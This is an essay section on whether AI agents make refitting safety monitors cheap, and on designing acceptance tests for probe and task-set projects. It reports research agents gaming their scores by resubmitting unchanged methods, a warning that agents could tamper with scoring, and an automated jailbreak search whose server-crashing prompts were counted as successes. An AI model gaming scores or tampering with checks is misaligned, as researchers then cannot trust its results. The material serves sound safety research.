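Both plans assume that people do the work. If AI agents could rebuild an output in a day, a team would have little reason to spend eight months on a pipeline or to worry about how soon a model will be replaced.

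Anthropic has come closest to taking this view. Its agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. On its *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic describes the result as evidence that automating this kind of research "is already practical". *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that fine-tunes models to fix safety failures with little human help.

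The most detailed evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten problems that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score. The agents could repeat this cycle for up to 48 hours.

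The score combines several benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the training has closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The evaluator then takes the geometric mean of these percentages across benchmarks. The mean is zero if any score fails to improve, so an agent can't do well by raising one score and ignoring the rest.

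The agents reduced all ten problems. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the processors. The researchers paid people $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven problems for which people had proposed any. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because they could learn from each result while people submitted an idea once. The agents' 85% is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

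In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated behavior audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This suggests that the approach is not limited to small models, although the test measured only the same ten problems.

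### What agents have done with probes and dictionaries

The agents in those experiments changed how models behave. Rebuilding a monitor is a different job, and the evidence there is less impressive.

Kramár and colleagues designed probes with AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between a standard probe and the best performance that seemed possible. Its best probe was about as good as the best one the researchers designed themselves. The researchers recommend such systems for problems with a clear numerical score, but report "a large overhead in building and iterating on a successful environment".

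Part of that overhead came from programs that scored well for the wrong reasons. In a related task, AlphaEvolve was supposed to write prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Some of its prompts were so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring code counted the missing answer as a success.

The search also automated work that a team doesn't need to repeat for every model. Labeling and checking are still the slow parts of a refit.

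*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports an encouraging result for feature dictionaries on artificial data. Claude, left to work overnight, raised a sparse autoencoder's F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95. F1 combines the share of a detector's positive results that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. With occasional human advice, Claude then reached 0.97, matching probes trained with the correct answers. But according to the discussion under the post, Claude may have fitted its method too closely to one synthetic model. Further tests were still to come, so this doesn't yet show that an agent can train a better dictionary for a real language model.

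Tan and colleagues tested ten agents on a real model, though the agents only searched a finished dictionary of 131,072 features. Each agent received 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and had to find the best feature for each. The agents wrote their own test sentences, looked at which features responded, and submitted one feature per concept.

| Measure | Best agent | Expert reference |
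|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 65.8 | 85.6 |
| Separating the concept from similar text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the model toward the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond to a concept, but much worse at finding features that, when strengthened, change what the model writes. On a four-point scale of how strongly the concept appeared in the output, the best agent's features added about 1.3 points and the experts' added 2.3. The agents also often misread their own measurements, so a team would still need a person to check the features before an auditor relied on them.

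### The costs that remain

Validation can be expensive even when the agents are cheap to run. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours testing Constitutional Classifiers++. That is nearly 11 person-months at 160 hours a month, and at $150 an hour it would cost about $260,000, roughly 270 times the cost of the five agents' 48-hour run.

A team doesn't have to repeat all of this for every refit, because it can run stored attacks against the new version. Cunningham and colleagues had about 7,000 attack conversations for their own comparisons. But old attacks can't show whether people will find new ones, so an important monitor needs at least some fresh testing after each refit.

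The one-month rebuild in plan B has to include this testing. If each output takes two months instead, and developers replace the target every 18 months, plan B provides 12 months of coverage for 12 team-months of work, the same as plan A.

Automated tests can also miss serious problems. Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its models and reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior that severe. It has since added tests for that behavior. An agent can train a model against a test like that only after people know the test is needed.

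Labeled data is easier to get than it used to be, at least where a written policy defines what is harmful. Anthropic's models generated the roughly 70,000 training prompts for the 2025 comparison from such a policy. For the later probes, using more than a quarter of the available data made no difference. Labeling other properties still requires experts. At Google DeepMind, cybersecurity specialists selected and labeled the short attack prompts, because requests to attack a system can look much like requests to defend one.

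Chen and colleagues' agents depended on people in a similar way. People chose three to five benchmarks for each problem, checked them, and kept another hidden. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to others. The researchers also note that benchmarks need adjusting for each model as tasks become too easy. Cheaper agents make good test sets more valuable, because each set can now guide hundreds of automated experiments.

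The agents do not control access to a model's weights. Chen and colleagues could work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 because Anthropic owns it, but an outside team with the same agents would still need the developer's permission.

Agents can also cheat, so their results need more checking. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the researchers warn that one that tried harder could tamper with the scoring.

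Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, raise the broader objection that research done by AI agents may contain serious mistakes that nobody notices, even when the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that people overlook. Agents built on the same model may also share blind spots.

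The last point affects how much a team can rely on automated checks. Suppose a faulty probe has a 10% chance of passing one check. If two checks are independent, it passes both only 1% of the time. If both come from copies of the same agent and miss the same faults, it still passes both 10% of the time, so the second check makes the team more confident without catching any more faults.

Chen and colleagues largely accept this limit, claiming success only for problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Refitting a probe for a known property is mostly such a problem, but deciding whether a new feature dictionary has captured everything important about a model is not. Agents will therefore probably reduce the work of rebuilding probes sooner than that of rebuilding dictionaries.

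As a rough calculation, suppose that three of the six months plan A spends on each output go to coding and experiments, and the other three to labels, access and validation. If agents reduce the coding and experiment time to almost nothing, each output takes three months. With replacement every nine months, plan A then covers 15 of the 24 months for 9 team-months of work, which is better than plan B in the original example. If agents also cut the time to build plan B's pipeline from eight months to five, plan B covers 16 months for 8 team-months.

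The plans end up almost equal, because nearly all the remaining work is preparing labels and tests, which a team needs under either plan. Before choosing, the team can have agents rebuild one output on an older model and record how many hours people still spend on labeling and checking. If those hours fall sharply on a second model, the labels and tests carry over and the pipeline is worth building. Otherwise, each new model will need almost as much human work as the last.

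## Choose the target and write its acceptance test

The break-even calculation favors a pipeline when developers replace the target model often. The team still has to decide what the pipeline should produce, who will use it, and how to tell whether it works. Focused research organizations (FROs) face the same questions before they start, and their founders have published what they learned.

### How FROs set their goals

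In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) asked the US government to create 16 focused research organizations (FROs), each with $25 million to $75 million and a term of five to seven years. They wanted each FRO to have an end point set in advance, so that it wouldn't drift into other projects or outlive its purpose. The government would renew an FRO only if it expected the extension to bring as much benefit as the original investment. Before closing, the FRO would bring together the people with a stake in its output, license or publish its intellectual property, and help its staff move on. A new company, a larger public project or a dedicated facility could then take over the work.

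Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded the non-profit Convergent Research in 2021 to put the idea into practice. Its *About FROs* describes grants of $20 million to $50 million, terms of three to seven years, and teams of 10 to 30 or more. Its *Get involved* adds that FROs use their later years to get other people to adopt what they have built. A two-year safety team has only months for that, so it needs to find its users before it starts building.

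The founders have since relaxed their approach to milestones. Marblestone and Gamick explain in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* that many early proposals copied the numerical milestones in US defense research contracts, but the right milestones proved hard to forecast years ahead. They now recommend a stable overall aim, intermediate goals that can change, and near-term plans revised several times a year. They also recommend go/no-go points, where the team tests the project's premise and may abandon the project.

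One FRO works on Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Lean FRO (2023) announced a five-year mission to make Lean self-sustaining. The organization has since produced tools that automate parts of proofs and a system called Verso that turns one source file into a PDF and an interactive web page. It still maintains these itself. At the end of the term, it plans to secure long-term funding and move to a foundation.

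Another FRO, [C]Worthy, builds models that quantify carbon removal. It partnered with CarbonPlan, an established climate data non-profit, to package and distribute them. CarbonPlan has its own users, but someone still has to correct the models when the science changes.

FROs in biology can more easily justify outputs tied to one specimen, because new versions don't replace their specimens every few months, as happens with AI models. Cultivarium, for example, has developed growth profiles, delivery protocols and molecular tools for more than 300 microbes.

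### A safety program that changed its goal

AI safety has attracted FRO proposals too. Convergent Research and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) invited ideas for British FROs and received nearly 100. Five teams joined a six-month residency to develop their concepts, including hardware-enabled governance of AI (using features of chips to check or enforce rules about how the chips are used). In 2026, Convergent Research announced the first two UK launches, one to map connections in living brains and the other to model ecosystems.

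ARIA also planned something close to an FRO within Safeguarded AI, its £59 million program. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original idea, a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within agreed limits. For a power grid, experts and AI assistants would write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety requirement, such as a maximum probability of harm. Another AI system would propose a way to run the grid and prove that it met the requirement, and a simple program would check the proof. ARIA wanted the program to end with a system that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one field where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

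ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, offered one non-profit £18 million to fine-tune frontier models for this work during 2026 and 2027. ARIA moved away from that plan in late 2025 and revised the whole program in May 2026. Its *Safeguarded AI* page gives the current goal.

| Part of the program | Plan in 2024 and 2025 | Plan since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A gatekeeper that gives AI systems quantitative safety guarantees | Tools that let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified code, control systems and models |
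| Specialized AI | £18 million for one non-profit | Dropped |
| Applications | Products or pilots in two to four fields, such as energy or supply chains, by the end of 2027 | Mainly cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects |
| Open-source toolkit | A modeling language, proof checker and user interfaces | Kept and expanded |

ARIA says this was because frontier AI advanced faster than it had projected. The applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI than a general chat interface. But ARIA had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and it says this turned out to be wrong. It also decided that a broader toolkit would achieve more than specialized AI systems built to use it.

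So ARIA dropped the fine-tuned models and kept the tools that later models could use. This is only one case, and it isn't yet clear that the new plan will work, but it fits the advice to tie as little as possible to today's models. ARIA could also change course because it funds many teams. It canceled the next round of non-cybersecurity applications and let existing projects finish. A team with a single deliverable can't spread its risk that way.

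The change also removed the toolkit's intended maintainer. Under the 2025 plan, the £18 million non-profit would have taken over code maintenance in August or September 2027. A safer plan would name a maintainer that already exists and doesn't depend on another part of the same program.

### Compare six targets

The next table applies the four-dependency test to six possible targets. The lifetimes are rough estimates based on the records covered earlier, except the one for labeled text, which is a guess.

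| Target | Main dependency | Expected useful life | Cost of renewal | Likely user | Possible maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature dictionary for one model | One checkpoint | About six months while the model is new, possibly years in research | New training and labels | Researchers studying that model | A site that hosts dictionaries |
| Dictionary-training pipeline with validation | Access to activations, and demand for dictionaries | Until a new architecture breaks it or users change technique | Training for each model, plus code repairs | Interpretability teams | A lab that trains dictionaries regularly |
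| Labeled text with a relabeling procedure | The definition of the property | Over a year if the labels describe the text | New examples and expert time | Teams that build monitors | The organization that owns the policy |
| Harness | Model interfaces | Years with constant upkeep, perhaps weeks without | Frequent code fixes | Evaluators | An existing harness project |
| Task set with a renewal process | Current ability of models | 3 to 10 months per version | New tasks, checks and human times | Evaluators | A testing organization with a budget for it |
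| Protocol adopted by outside auditors | Agreement among auditors | A year or more between corrections | Mostly analysis and discussion | Auditors and those who rely on them | A lead auditor or standards body |

A dictionary for one model is the right choice when people will keep using that model and have a question that calls for exploration. Suppose a company has committed to one open-weight version for three years and wants to know why the model sometimes gives dangerous advice. If nobody has published a dictionary for that version, a team could finish one for a single layer within months, leaving the company more than two years to use it. A developer's staff may also need a dictionary to investigate a model before release, even if they replace the model soon afterward.

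The pipeline makes sense when several groups intend to train dictionaries anyway. Because there is no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality, they may get more from the pipeline's validation tests than from its training code. The team should drop this target if the pilot shows no advantage over simpler tools.

Labeled text is probably the best default for a small outside team with access to experts but not to closed weights. The same examples can train a probe or a text classifier, or serve as a test set, so they remain useful if one of those techniques falls out of favor. If any labels describe a model's behavior, the team also has to deliver a relabeling procedure that others can follow.

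A new harness is rarely worth building while Inspect is maintained. An extension to Inspect is a good target if it adds something evaluators need and the maintainers agree to accept the code.

A task set suits a team whose user has agreed to pay for renewing it. A protocol suits a team that has two or more auditors willing to try it, particularly if their results conflict because they count something differently, such as runs where a model cheats. Writing the protocol may take only a few months, so the team can spend the rest of the term testing and revising it with the auditors.

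### What an acceptance test must fix in advance

"Release dictionaries for model X" is a poor target because the team can meet it by uploading files that nobody opens. A better target describes what outsiders can do with the output on a model that didn't exist when the team finished it. The team and its funder should agree on these points in writing:

- the date after which the team can't change the output;
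- a rule for choosing the model, so that nobody can pick a convenient one;
- who applies the output, and what help they may have;
- how much time and computing power they may use;
- the score they must reach, and the alternative they must compare it with.

The comparison has to allow for progress outside the team. ARIA's 2025 call asked applicants to measure a baseline with off-the-shelf tools, then predict how their own work and general improvements in AI would change their results. Suppose a team promises a monitor that catches 80% of harmful requests, when the best off-the-shelf tool catches 60%. If that tool improves to 85% by the end of the term, the team can keep its promise and still deliver a monitor that nobody needs. Outsiders should therefore measure the baseline again on the day of the test.

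### A test for a probe pipeline

A weak acceptance test would be "Release probes for model X with an AUROC of at least 0.95." The team could pass it with an outdated model, its own test prompts, and its own staff fitting the probes. The probes could still raise far too many false alarms at the threshold in use. The following test, whose numbers are all illustrative, is harder to pass without building something useful.

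| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Freeze | At the end of month 16, the team publishes its code, labeled prompts and instructions |
| Models | At the start of month 20, the funder takes the two newest open-weight models from different developers that have at least 7 billion parameters and came out after the freeze |
| Testers | Two engineers from another organization use the published package without help from the team |
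| Limits | They have ten working days and 200 GPU-hours per model |
| Work | They fit a probe and set a threshold for each of three kinds of harmful request |
| Test data | An outside group supplies 500 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts for each kind, which the team has never seen |
| Accuracy | In all six cases, the probe catches at least 80% of harmful prompts and flags fewer than 2% of harmless ones |
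| Baseline | The probe catches at least as many harmful prompts as the best available text classifier that adds no more than 2% to the model's computation |

At the current pace of releases, three months should be long enough for suitable models to appear. If only one developer releases a suitable model in that time, the funder can run the test on that model first and add another later.

The team has to aim for a true recall above 80%. If the probe's true recall is exactly 80%, each measured result will reach 80% only about half the time, and all six will reach it only about 2% of the time, assuming they are independent. If the true recall is 84%, all six will reach 80% about 96% of the time.

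Testing in month 20 leaves up to four months for repairs. If the engineers fail because the instructions left out a step, the team can add it and repeat the test with different engineers, since the original pair now know too much. If the probe works on one model but not the other, the team may need to narrow its claim to certain architectures.

The team can run the test on open-weight models without any developer's permission. But if the intended user is a developer with closed models, its staff should also run the pipeline on one of those models and report the scores, because code that works on open models may not fit the developer's internal systems.

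### A test for a task set

The target "Publish 200 tasks that today's best models fail" is weak for a different reason. Every model fails a task with a broken scoring rule, so the team could meet the target most easily by writing bad tasks. The team could also meet it with tasks that every model solves three months later.

In a stronger version, the team freezes 120 tasks, the scoring code and a written renewal procedure at the end of month 16. In month 20, outside groups use them on models released after the freeze, and the set passes if it meets four conditions:

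1. Two groups separately run the same model, with five attempts per task, and finish within five working days. Their overall scores differ by no more than 5 percentage points.
2. The best of three new models scores between 10% and 80%.
3. Expert reviewers find no more than 2 faulty tasks in a random sample of 40.
4. Another group follows the renewal procedure and writes 10 new tasks within 20 working days. At least 8 pass the same review, and the best model fails at least 3 of them.

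Each task gets five attempts because with only one, luck alone could produce a gap of more than 5 points between the groups. The review of 40 tasks is less reliable. If 12 of the 120 tasks are faulty, the set still has about a 17% chance of passing, though the chance is below 1% if 24 are faulty. A funder that can't accept 12 faulty tasks should pay for reviewers to check all 120.

A simple forecast shows why the renewal condition belongs in the test. Suppose the best model solves 20% of the tasks today, and the unsolved share halves every six months. After 18 months, the unsolved share is down from 80% to 10%, so the best model scores 90% and the set is too easy. Starting with harder tasks helps little, because even if the best model solved none of them today, it would score 87.5% after 18 months at the same rate of progress.

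The score range doesn't work for a safety test, because a model with almost no failures may really be safe. The funder can instead ask another group to make ten models with planted flaws and ten similar models without them. The funder might accept the test if it flags at least eight of the flawed models and no more than one of the others. Passing wouldn't show that the test can catch a more capable model that recognizes when it is being tested.

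### Early signs of trouble

A general tool can pass its acceptance test and still have no users. Marblestone and Gamick warn that a new tool needs an active user base, not just a proof of concept. Convergent Research therefore spends much of its proposal review on how researchers would use the output. If everyone outside the team praises the tool after six months but nobody has tried it on their own data, that is an early warning. The team should then ask one potential user to choose the next feature, or drop the tool if nobody wants to choose one.

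A proposed standard can lose to a rival even if it is technically better, much as Inspect replaced METR's own harness. The team should check which format other groups use to publish new work. If its partners are writing converters to a rival format, the team should adopt that format while it still has time to move its tasks across.

A team can fail to get access to frontier weights because of delay as well as refusal. A developer may be supportive for a year without assigning anyone to run the team's code. If the team has no written agreement after three months, it should plan around open-weight models and treat later access as a bonus.

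Maintenance funding can disappear even when a project is doing well. In 2025, Knowledge Futures, the non-profit that runs the open publishing platform PubPub, was ahead of its revenue goals and expected to support itself by the end of 2026. But according to its *Not Enough* (2025), its funder did not pay the promised second half of a grant. After five months of negotiation, the funder offered a small amount of bridge funding and set new milestones.

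PubPub stayed online because engineers cut its server costs. Knowledge Futures' *A Path Forward for PubPub* (2026) reports that these costs fell by more than a factor of ten, so money set aside for hosting through 2026 would last several more years. A safety team can prepare for a shortage of hosting money by making its output cheap to keep online, for example as plain files instead of a live service.

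A maintainer can also keep a tool running without developing it further. After about seven years, the small software non-profit QURI stopped new development and research but promised to maintain its key software. That arrangement would be enough for labeled text or a written protocol, but not for a task set, which needs new tasks when models improve.

A small job is the best early test of a future maintainer. By month 16, the maintainer should have fixed one bug and published one release without the team's help. If it hasn't found time for that while the team is still there to answer questions, it probably won't find time later.

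### When to change the target

Lean FRO switched from yearly to six-month plans in September 2026 because its field was changing too quickly. It also declined to build the debugging tools users kept asking for, because AI agents were already good at finding and fixing bugs. A safety team can likewise drop a feature that better models will soon make unnecessary.

For the two-year probe project, the checks might look like this.

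| Month | Check | Change if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Two outside groups have tried a rough version, and any developer access is in writing | Choose a different user, or switch to open-weight models |
| 8 | An outsider can run the pipeline on a model released since the project began, within three weeks | Cover one kind of request instead of three, and simplify the setup |
| 12 | The probe still beats the best off-the-shelf alternative at the same running cost | Deliver the labeled text and tests, and stop developing probes |
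| 16 | The future maintainer has published a release without help | Reduce the output to what the maintainer will accept |

The month 12 check is the most important one for deciding whether to change the target, because half the budget is left and the labeled prompts are useful either way. If the team changed the target after month 16, outsiders would have too little time to test the new one.

The team also needs a rule against lowering the standard just because the project is about to miss it. Each change should come with a dated explanation of what happened outside the project, such as the release of a new model that does the job without a probe. The funder should approve the change before anyone sees the acceptance results. If the probe catches only 70% of harmful prompts in month 20, the team should report that it missed its 80% target. Users may still find the probe useful at 70%, but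 they need the original target to judge whether the method is worth more money.
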